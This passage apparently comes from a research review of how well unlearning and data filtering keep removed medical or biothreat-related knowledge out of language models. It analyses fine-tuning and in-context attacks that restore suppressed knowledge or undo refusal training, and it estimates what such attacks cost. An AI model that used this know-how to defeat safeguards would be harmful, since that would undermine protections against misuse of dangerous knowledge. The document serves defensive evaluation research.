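Relearning can also take far more tokens than it does for a filtered model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of web text, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. They report the tokens needed for relearning as a multiple of what the filtered model needs, which equals one minus the savings. For a model with about a billion parameters, the multiple was 20, so savings were about −19, and general loss had hardly changed. A badly tuned attack is unlikely to explain this result, because they searched for the learning rate and schedule that needed the fewest tokens on each model.

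Removal alone can't explain a factor of 20 unless the filter missed a lot of medical text. Gradient ascent may also have made medicine harder for the network to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to future work.

Their absolute numbers also differ greatly from those for Wikipedia. A filtered model of 224 million parameters reached its target after only 0.12 million tokens of medical papers, while the Wikipedia model, which is close in size, took 85 to 92 million tokens of biology. This may be partly because the papers differ in style from the web text used in training. A little fine-tuning would teach the model that style, which could lower the loss to the target before the model had learned much medicine. So a multiple of 20 in one experiment and a multiple of 1 in another can't be converted into a common number of tokens.

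### Leakage: loss as a quantity of text

In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues could control exactly how much of the forget set went unlabelled. This let them ask how much the model had learned from the Spanish that SGTM failed to mask. They answered by training a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish. Each one gives a point on a curve that relates the number of Spanish tokens seen to the loss on Spanish. For an SGTM model, one finds its loss on the curve and reads off the equivalent exposure:

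$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw}}$$

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or 0.0067, so about 150 unlabelled tokens had as much effect on the model as one token in ordinary training. For a filtered model, leakage is 1 by definition, because every Spanish token the filter misses trains the model in the ordinary way.

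The experiment tested models from 8 to 64 million parameters. The largest had leakage of 0.005 to 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish went unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. If that trend continues in models larger than those tested, SGTM would have its greatest advantage over filtering in large models with unreliable labels.

Leakage compares the unlearned model with a series of models that saw known amounts of the data, rather than with a single model that saw none, so an intermediate result corresponds to an amount of exposure. Savings of 0.85 show that a model can still skip most of the work of relearning biology after RMU, but they don't show how much biology a model would have to train on to relearn it as quickly.

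Leakage has a weakness as a measure because it depends on loss before any attack. Deleting weights can raise the loss without removing everything the model learned, and Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for absurdly low probabilities for this measurement. The 965,000-token figure may therefore be too low. Lee, Foote and colleagues' exposed copy would have had leakage close to zero, even though it quickly relearned Korean.

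Running the relearning attack on every ordinary model in the series would avoid this problem. One would plot the number of steps each model needs to relearn, instead of its loss, against the number of forget-set tokens it had seen, and find the exposure at which an ordinary model needs as many steps as the tested model. This would take several training runs and an attack on each model, which is feasible at 64 million parameters but quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

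## Medical knowledge: how the choice of filter changes the baseline

In the Wikipedia experiment, RMU's savings were nearly the same against either of two filters, at 0.85 and 0.86. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared three filters that differ much more. In their results, one RMU model has savings of 0.33, 0.67 or 0.92, depending on which filter stands in for the never-exposed model.

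Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The forget set is medicine, which stands in for dangerous knowledge, as biology did in the Wikipedia model. Here, the models should keep biology and other neighbouring subjects.

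### Dropping documents or hiding words

The three filters work as follows:

- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels medical and leaves the rest untouched.
- Loss masking keeps every document, but training ignores the model's errors on individual tokens that another classifier labels medical.
- Token removal ignores those errors too, and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

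Suppose a page about hospital routines contains the sentence "Before lunch, the nurse will insert the catheter and tidy the room." If document filtering keeps the page, the model learns from the whole sentence. Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "insert the catheter", but it still uses those words as context for predicting the ones that follow. Under token removal, placeholders replace "insert the catheter" in the model's input.

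Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens by running sample texts through Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into features that people can describe. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a marked token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

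A model trained on document-filtered data is still trained on a lot of medical text. The token classifier finds medical tokens in about 77% of documents, but the document classifier labels only 18% as medical. Even if the document filter keeps every document without medical tokens, at least seven in ten of the documents it keeps contain some. More than a fifth of the kept documents are over 10% medical, since 37% of all documents are and the filter drops only 18%. The filter also discards a lot of non-medical text, because only half the tokens in the documents it drops are medical.

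After chat training, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on document-filtered text still seems to show some of that leftover medical knowledge in its answers. Asked how to treat a clot in an artery, it suggested anticoagulants and blood thinners. The loss-masked model called the clot an infection of the heart and liver, and on another question it attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Claude Sonnet 4 graded a larger set of answers and also found that quality dropped less with document filtering than with either token filter. Document filtering still removed a lot of medical knowledge, since all the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

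### One unlearned model against three baselines

The attacker fine-tunes each model on research papers from PubMed, a medical database, until its loss on held-out PubMed papers matches the unmodified model's. Rathi and Radford tried a range of learning rates and picked the one that reached this target in the fewest steps. They say they did this separately for each model, but their published settings list only one rate per model size. If the filtered and unlearned models of one size shared a rate, some may have relearned more slowly than they would have at their own best rate.

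For comparison, RMU was applied for 1,000 steps, with PubMed documents as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to reach the target, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The table converts these ratios into savings, with each filter in turn as the baseline.

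| Model under attack | Tokens to target (RMU = 1) | Savings against document filtering | Savings against loss masking | Savings against token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Loss masking | 3 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Token removal | 13 | −7.7 | −3.3 | 0 |

For the same attack on the same RMU model, RMU looks fairly resistant when the baseline is document filtering and barely resistant when it is token removal. Restoring the RMU model's medical knowledge takes two-thirds as much work as teaching medicine to a model trained with document filtering, but only 8% as much as teaching it to a model trained with token removal.

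With token removal as the baseline, document filtering has savings of 0.88, almost as bad as RMU. The paper's claim that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning holds for token removal, but for document filtering the factor is 1.5.

Before the attack, RMU's loss on medical text was 10.73, which made it look like the most thorough method by a wide margin. This was about three times the token-removal model's loss and not far below the 11.5 expected from guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary. RMU's loss fell steeply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually, so most of its high starting loss must have come from a disruption that was easy to repair.

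Some of the disruption is harder to repair. In their experiments with medical text, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that were already filtered, and the resulting models needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as document-filtered ones. The filtered models had little medicine left to lose, so the extra tokens probably reflect interference with learning. That would explain why the result appears to reverse Rathi and Radford's ranking. If RMU slowed learning similarly in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model, its savings against document filtering would be about 0.5 without that interference, instead of 0.33. The adjustment is rough because the two teams used different RMU settings and optimizers.

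### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's most striking number is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal, against about 30-fold for document filtering. These figures do not measure resistance to relearning. They compare pretraining runs, and no attacker is involved. As in the Wikipedia experiment, a curve for unfiltered models gives the compute needed to reach the filtered model's loss, and the slowdown is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

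$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered, same medical loss}}}$$

When training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a factor of 7,000 in compute is a factor of about 84 in size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 may depend on extrapolating beyond the measured range.

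An attacker can fine-tune the filtered model, building on what it has already learned, instead of repeating the pretraining. Token removal produces a compute slowdown more than 200 times as large as document filtering does, but relearning takes only about 9 times as much fine-tuning.

The slowdown also has the same weakness as the leakage measure from the bilingual stories, because it relies on loss before any attack. RMU's starting loss of 10.73 would give it a larger slowdown than any of the filters, yet RMU was the easiest to undo. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem with loss masking, which acts directly on the model's predictions of medical tokens and so has an advantage when the test measures loss on those tokens. This was one reason they also tested their largest models on exams and open questions.

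### When a falling share hides a rising cost

Rathi and Radford report the compute needed for relearning as a share of pretraining compute. This share falls as models grow, and it falls faster for models unlearned with RMU than for filtered models. They conclude that the gap in robustness between filtering and RMU will widen with scale.

Pretraining and fine-tuning take about the same number of operations per token on a given model, so the share is roughly the number of attack tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The share can therefore fall because pretraining used more tokens, even if the attack uses as much compute as before.

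The largest model trained on about 30 times as many tokens as the smallest. Even if both needed the same number of attack tokens, attack tokens as a share of training tokens would be about 30 times lower for the largest model.

Glarou and Jaggi publish the token counts, which make it possible to compare the units. They also trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and these are the costs of bringing two of their document-filtered models to the unmodified model's loss on PubMed papers:

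| Size of filtered model | Attack tokens | Share of pretraining | Attack compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 9 × 10¹³ |
| 1,030 million parameters | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

From the smaller model to the larger one, the share of the developer's training run fell about twelvefold and the number of tokens fell by about a quarter, while the compute rose sevenfold. The share is useful for comparing the attacker's effort with the developer's, but the compute determines how much chip time an attacker has to rent, and the number of tokens determines how many papers they have to collect.

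Comparisons between methods at a given size are unaffected, because pretraining compute is the same for each. RMU's steeper decline may still have a cause other than model size. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings for every model, including the strength of the push towards a random direction. Glarou and Jaggi note that activations differ in magnitude between models, so the same setting is a different intervention in each. When they tuned RMU separately at each size, its cost relative to filtering barely changed, from 1.34 times at 113 million parameters to 1.47 times at about a billion. This isn't a direct test of the trend, since they started from filtered models, but poorly matched settings may explain part of the steeper decline.

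### Is token removal the truer baseline?

Token removal looks like the best substitute for a never-exposed model, because it also hides the medical tokens that document filtering and loss masking leave visible to the model. It is still incomplete, since the token classifier disagrees with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A model that had seen no medicine might therefore relearn more slowly than the token-removal model, and RMU's savings would then be above 0.92.

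Loss masking could also set the baseline too low. An attacker needs more than four times as much training to relearn the knowledge after token removal as after loss masking. The choice of tokens can't explain the difference, because both methods filter the same ones. Loss masking may leave some knowledge behind, since a model that reads "catheter" thousands of times can learn something about the word from the ordinary words that follow it, even if it is never trained to predict "catheter" itself. If so, token removal is the better baseline.

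The placeholders themselves could also slow later learning. They break up the context in which the model learns the ordinary words around medical ones. When the model is then trained on PubMed papers, where medical sentences are whole, it may need extra training just to use that context. A model trained on unbroken text with no medical content would not have this problem. If the effect is large, the token-removal model learns too slowly to be a fair baseline, and RMU's savings look too high.

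General damage is probably not the explanation, because the token-removal model did about as well as the document-filtered one on exam questions in science and the humanities, and only slightly worse in biology. Missing biology knowledge may matter more in Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, where token removal raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01 over the unmodified model's, and document filtering raised it by 0.44. As with the strict Wikipedia filter, that missing background could slow relearning.

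Glarou and Jaggi also found a much smaller advantage for token removal than Rathi and Radford did. At 113 million parameters, an attacker needed 1.26 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo document filtering, and at about a billion, 2.16 times as many. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply a factor of about 9 at 1.8 billion. One reason may be that Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter, set to catch 99% of medical documents even though more than half of what it dropped would be harmless. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that best balanced missed documents against wrongly dropped ones, and at that balance Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would have missed 15% of medical documents. If leftover medical text makes document filtering easy to undo, catching more of it should narrow the gap. But the teams also used different optimizers and classifiers, and the larger factor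 comes from a larger model, so the filter's strictness may explain only some of the difference.

These attacks were also very short. Each step used 40,960 tokens, and the billion-parameter filtered model reached the target after about two and a half steps. Rathi and Radford used steps of the same size. If their attacks were similarly brief, the difference between RMU and document filtering could be only a step or two, although a factor of 13 would be harder to dismiss.

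The target itself may be a bigger problem. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions at the moment when their PubMed loss first matched the unmodified model's. These are the results for 521 million parameters, given as the loss on correct answers above that of the unmodified model:

| Model | Before the attack | On reaching the PubMed target |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
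| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |

The document-filtered model met the PubMed target for having "relearned" medicine, but it did slightly worse on medical questions than before the attack. This supports the earlier suggestion that a short attack mostly teaches the style of research papers, which the unmodified model hadn't been trained on. Token removal slightly improved results on the questions but left the model far behind the unmodified one.

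Rathi and Radford used the same kind of text and the same target, so their ratios of 1.5, 3 and 13 may partly measure how fast each model adapts to medical papers. That would make the test especially sensitive to any handicap caused by placeholders. Using the unmodified model's loss on medical questions as the target would come closer to measuring medical knowledge, though the attack would probably have to be much longer.

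To separate missing knowledge from broken context, which changing the target would not do, one could train another model after deleting every sentence that contains a medical token, instead of putting placeholders inside it. The remaining sentences would be whole. If this model relearned much faster under the same attack, the placeholders would be the likely cause, since it would have read no more medicine than the token-removal model. If it relearned just as slowly, token removal would be a much more credible baseline, but some doubt would remain. Deleting whole sentences also removes ordinary words, including some biology, and that loss could slow relearning enough to hide a real handicap caused by the placeholders. To check for this, one could train a further model after removing the same amount of non-medical text from the same documents but keeping their medical sentences.

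## Biothreat-related knowledge: ten thousand steps of fine-tuning on filtered models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtered models themselves in *Deep Ignorance*, whereas the experiments described so far mostly used them as a standard for judging something else. They wanted to know whether a developer could publish a model's weights, letting anyone fine-tune it, and still keep it from acquiring biothreat-related knowledge. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, almost four times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest, and their fine-tuning attack ran for about ten thousand steps.

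### Two filters and an unfiltered model

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and more questions with answers. The filtered models trained on more of the remaining text to make up for what the filters removed. A single training run took about 15,600 hours of chip time, and one computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the runs.

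Both filters use a list of 6,178 terms. The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two of them, which is 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final mixture. The weak filter does the same to the web documents, but in the final mixture it keeps flagged documents that a classifier labels harmless, so it removes only 5%. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training.

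On a test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, and roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Nine-tenths of the relevant documents in that set were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the list may miss more on ordinary web pages. The filtered models come close to never having seen relevant text, but some probably got through.

### What a model can score without the knowledge

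The measure is the biology part of WMDP, whose questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Many of them are easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the multiple-choice version, they showed three other language models the answers without the questions and discarded the 405 questions (out of 1,273) that all three got right. For the cloze version, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable answer.

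| Model before any attack | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Both filtered models score about at chance on the cloze questions. On multiple choice they score nine or ten points above chance, which looks like a lot of leftover knowledge, since the unfiltered model scores only 18 points above chance.

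Much of that may still be guesswork. The three models that answered without seeing the questions were right 50% to 55% of the time on the full set. After the 405 questions that all three got right are removed, they still score 27% to 34%, not far below the filtered models' 34% to 35%. The comparison is rough, because all three are much larger than the filtered models, and a model with knowledge of biology can recognise a true statement without seeing the question. But 25% is probably too low an estimate of what guessing would score on this version of the test.

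O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filters had only left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on almost 99,000 exam questions, filtered with the list of terms. Both models gained about two points (2.07 and 1.96), so the gap between them stayed about the same. This result rules out unfamiliarity with the format as the cause of the gap and shows that fine-tuning can raise a score by two points without teaching any of the filtered material. Some of the experiments with fictitious authors lacked this kind of control.

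The gaps that the attack has to close are small, about 8 to 12 points depending on the filter and the version of the test. Sampling error on a single score is around one and a half points.

### The attack and its outcome

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two post-training safeguards to the unfiltered model. The first is circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on forget-set data and failed on the image classifiers. The second is circuit breaking with an adversary that disturbs the activations during training to bring out the suppressed knowledge, so that the model learns to resist such attempts.

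The attack fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens, in two passes over WMDP's forget set of 24,453 papers. This data suits the test unusually well because the benchmark's writers drew questions from some of the same papers.

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research organisation that led the training, reports that the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but at the end of the attack they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues plot these results as curves but do not list the final scores.

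A second attack fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. It quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' biothreat knowledge, as one would expect of models that never saw the data.

The rise in scores under the main attack may not all reflect knowledge, either. In a separate experiment, the team mixed biology documents with deliberately false content into the last stage of training, hoping to make filtered models more resistant to relearning. The false documents slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test. On other tests they often raised the filtered models' scores, although they contained no correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions. If so, the real papers in the attack can presumably have the same effect, and a filtered model's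 scores may rise before it has learned many of the facts.

### Resistant compared with what

EleutherAI counts a model as tamper-resistant if its score after the attack stays below that of the unfiltered model. This comparison measures how much filtering delays an attacker, but not how much the filter missed. If the filter had caught everything, the filtered model would be the never-exposed model, and its savings would be zero however quickly it learned. A slow learning curve shows that the subject is hard to learn from these papers, but the curve would look much the same if a little of the subject had slipped through the filter.

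Attacking models whose filters let more text through would help show whether leftover text speeds up relearning. The team has released one whose filter removed only 0.9% of the web documents and 2% of the final mixture, but did not include it in these attacks. If that model relearned much faster than the strong-filter model, leftover text would clearly matter, and the text that the strong filter missed might matter too.

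The baseline can also move. EleutherAI reports that the scores of all the models improved, and there is a hint of how much in the version that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published at a conference. Their chart of cloze scores during the attack has an axis that reaches 45%, while the unfiltered model starts at 36.3%. Since the filtered models stay below it, the unfiltered model probably climbed several points itself. One can then measure a filtered model's progress against where the unfiltered model started or against where it finished:

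$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}}{U - F_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $F$ is the filtered model's score and $U$ is the unfiltered model's, taken either before or after the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack raises the filtered model's score from 25% to 31% and the unfiltered model's from 36% to 42%. The attack has then closed 55% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting score, but 35% of the gap to its final score.

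Because the filtered models' curves end below the target, the experiments show only that relearning takes more than 305 million tokens under the attacks tried. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, misstate this lower bound as an upper one when they write that recovering the lost performance takes "up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps". (Their own experiments found that fine-tuning could also restore what filtering had removed from models of biological sequences.) A University of Oxford press release (2025) instead overstates the resistance, quoting Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, although the curves rose during fine-tuning. EleutherAI is more careful, and says that it does not expect filtering to withstand an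 arbitrary amount of good data.

The shape of an unfinished curve also doesn't show where the curve will end up. The attack trained the model on the same papers twice, so the second half of training contained no new text. If a curve flattens in that half, the model may be slow to learn, or it may have already learned most of what it could from those papers. Training on new papers would distinguish between these explanations.

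The best attack also probably got further than the plotted curves show, because each curve averages four runs, two that adjusted all of the model's weights and two that trained only a small set of added ones. An attacker would keep whichever run did best, as Lee and colleagues did with their ten attacks. O'Brien and colleagues do shade the spread around each average, and they acknowledge that attacks like theirs can only put a lower limit on the worst case.

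An unfinished curve is more informative about the other models in the experiment. Measured against the filtered model, the savings of circuit breaking have a lower limit, because the filtered model needs at least the full 10,000 steps to reach the target. If a circuit-broken model reached the target again after, hypothetically, 500 steps, its savings would be at least 1 − 500/10,000, or 0.95. A longer attack could only raise that number. So the conclusion that circuit breaking left most of the knowledge in place doesn't depend on seeing the filtered models reach the target.

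The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the full benchmark, and spent the rest of its budget on filtered models. Other open models of similar size do better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 46% on the cloze questions, ten points above the unfiltered model. A better-trained unfiltered model would have set a higher target, which the filtered models would have needed even longer to reach. But an attacker could also download Llama instead of fine-tuning a filtered model, which doesn't matter for a research model but would for a real release.

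Putting the missing information in the prompt can also get around filtering, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking was much more effective against this method. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking also resisted it, until the researchers combined the passage with fine-tuning. They add that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it.

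### Ten thousand steps in other units

Each step of this attack uses 16 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in total. At that rate, 305 million tokens take about 9,300 steps, which the researchers round up to 10,000. Each step of the original training run used 4.19 million tokens, so the whole attack uses as many tokens as about 73 of that run's roughly 131,000 steps.

The next table compares three attacks on filtered models in the same units. For the Wikipedia model, the figures for compute and share of training include the ordinary text that made up half of each batch.

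| Attack on a filtered model | Steps as reported | Forget-set tokens | Steps of 32,768 tokens | Compute (operations) | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000, target not reached | 305 million | 9,300 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.055% |
| Wikipedia model, strict filter, 254 million parameters | 350 | 92 million | 2,800 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter, 1,030 million parameters | about 2.5 | 0.10 million | 3 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0005% |

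The *Deep Ignorance* attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models ran for 29 times as many steps, as reported, as the attack on the Wikipedia model, but it used only 3.3 times as many forget-set tokens. It used each paper twice, so it had about 152 million unique tokens. The Wikipedia attack used less than one pass over its biology text, which makes the ratio of unique text about 1.7. The compute ratio is much higher, at 45, because the *Deep Ignorance* models are so much larger. As a share of the developer's own training, however, the *Deep Ignorance* attack is smaller by a factor of 65.

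Both papers give their headline results in steps, but the factor of 29 doesn't measure how much text or chip time an attacker needs.

Different targets, rather than different units, explain the gap between the 0.10 million tokens in the row for Glarou and Jaggi and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi's target was a loss on medical papers, which a filtered model can apparently reach by picking up the style, whereas the target in *Deep Ignorance* is a score on questions. Glarou and Jaggi also continued some attacks up to 0.08% of pretraining to follow the scores on questions further. That share is larger than the 0.055% in *Deep Ignorance*, but for their billion-parameter model it is only about 16 million tokens, a nineteenth of the *Deep Ignorance* total.

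O'Brien and colleagues claim to beat earlier safeguards by more than an order of magnitude, and they list the fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier papers for comparison with their own. All of those attacks used fewer than 1,300 examples except one by Tamirisa and colleagues and one by Qi and colleagues. Łucki and colleagues used 1,000 examples but ran the most steps of any earlier attack. The last column below gives the number of examples that a model processed, counting repeats (steps × batch size).

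| Attack | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The new attack is the largest in every column except batch size, but the margin depends on the column. It has ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues' attack, but only 2.5 times as many examples processed and 1.6 times as many unique ones. Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but showed the model about a twentieth as much data. Even the last column is approximate, because the list gives the highest value each paper reported for any experiment, so the largest batch and the longest run may come from different attacks. The list also omits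 the length of the examples, which is needed to count tokens.

The list also records how long researchers ran each attack, and some of the earlier runs continued well after the attack had succeeded. The order-of-magnitude claim therefore can't come from dividing one row by another. It rests on the separate finding that earlier safeguards give way within a few hundred steps, together with the filtered models' failure to reach the target in 10,000. The claim is sound as a comparison between circuit breaking and filtering under one attack with one batch size.

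O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier is low in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the attack takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50. The rule of thumb for compute gives almost the same figure, about nine hours on the chip assumed in the earlier examples. The attack stopped short of success, which would have cost more than $50.

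O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the tighter limit. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions together cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that suitable training data for a truly dangerous subject could take tens of thousands of dollars and much expert time. That is plausible, but the benchmark's price is weak evidence for it, since part of the money went on writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. They also note that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works. Until someone does, the number of unique tokens is probably the best available measure of how much harder filtering makes an attacker's job, and the paper's headline figure of 300 million tokens is twice that number.

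### Filtering toxic text instead of facts

Other groups had found filtering much less useful. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text after removing toxic and harmful content. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on the unfiltered text. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of those models, one filtered and one unfiltered, both already trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuning attack ran for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. Another language model then graded the answers to 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it complied much more readily when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly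 in biology, worked well on these models.

They explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small fraction of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources, and a model can't produce the fact without having learned it somewhere. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact, and a model trained on ordinary English already has almost everything it needs to do either.

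At most, a filter can make an attacker do as much fine-tuning as a model that never saw the data would need. For the biology questions, that was more than 305 million tokens on the models tested. For compliance, the filtered model seems to learn the behaviour from a few thousand examples, so even a perfect filter would have delayed an attacker very little. The unfiltered model was hardly faster, which suggests that having read toxic text helped it little. The weak result therefore doesn't mean that Maini and colleagues' filter let too much through, since there may have been very little for it to keep out.

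The contrast is suggestive, but almost everything else differs between the two experiments. The models in the toxicity test are a quarter of the size and had been instruction-trained. The attack ran for an eighth as many steps, and the score was a judgement of how far a model complied rather than a count of correct answers. A firmer test would train another 6.9-billion-parameter model on text filtered for toxicity, compare it with the same unfiltered model, and fine-tune it on the same number of tokens. If the explanation is right, that model should reach the unfiltered model's level of compliance early in the attack, while the models filtered for biology should still score below the unfiltered model at the end of their own fine-tuning.

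## Large models with no never-exposed version: substitutes for the baseline

The *Deep Ignorance* models are much smaller than the ones companies release, yet few researchers could afford to train even models of that size. Most researchers who test unlearning start from a finished model such as Llama or Zephyr and have no version trained without the forget set. They have to assume what that version's relearning curve would look like or settle for a narrower conclusion.

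### Testing on facts that the attack did not supply

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. They designed a test in which the never-exposed model's score is known in advance.

A developer unlearns a set of facts. An evaluator splits the set at random into two parts, T and V, fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and tests it on V. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T. The argument has four steps:

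1. The facts are independent, so nobody could work out a fact in V from T and the rest of the training data.
2. Fine-tuning on T therefore can't teach V, and a model that never saw either part would stay at the level of guessing.
3. The same unlearning run suppressed both parts, so training that undoes the suppression of T may also undo it for V.
4. If accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the answers must have been in the weights.

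The goal behind this test is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the weights of a model that had fully unlearned the date should not differ in any predictable way. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

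Because the attack can't teach the answers, it can be fairly large. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They used dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions split by subject, and the 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions that remained after they removed similar ones. They also used random birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model.

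The invented birthdays allowed a direct check of independence. A model that had never learned them went through the same attack, and its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The excess may be mostly noise, because the procedure tries six learning rates, tests after each of six epochs, and keeps the best score. The other three datasets have no such control, since Llama 3 was presumably trained on text about most of the events. Their independence depends on how carefully Deeb and Roger chose the questions, and the experiment with Phi-1.5 and the fictitious authors showed that held-out scores can rise even in a model with no knowledge of the answers to recover.

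They report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unmodified model after the attack}}$$

Among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, the rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method tested: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. Pushing RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25% still didn't prevent the attack from restoring much of the model's knowledge of dates.

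Attacking the unmodified model too is sensible because it accounts for any skill at the test format that the attack adds. But the recovery rate doesn't subtract the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% here. If the unmodified model scores 60% after the attack, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 52.8%. Its lead over guessing is then 79% of the unmodified model's lead. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42%.

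This matters for the invented birthdays, where RMU's recovery rate was again high but the rates for GradDiff and training on wrong answers were below 35%. A model that never learned the birthdays would have a rate of at least 31%, since the unmodified model can't score above 100%. GradDiff and training on wrong answers were therefore at most about four points above the never-exposed level. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are stored more superficially in the model and are easier to remove. If so, TOFU and similar benchmarks make unlearning look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, though this comparison is based on only one set of fine-tuned facts.

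That result also depended on replacing duplicate names in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery with those two methods disappeared.

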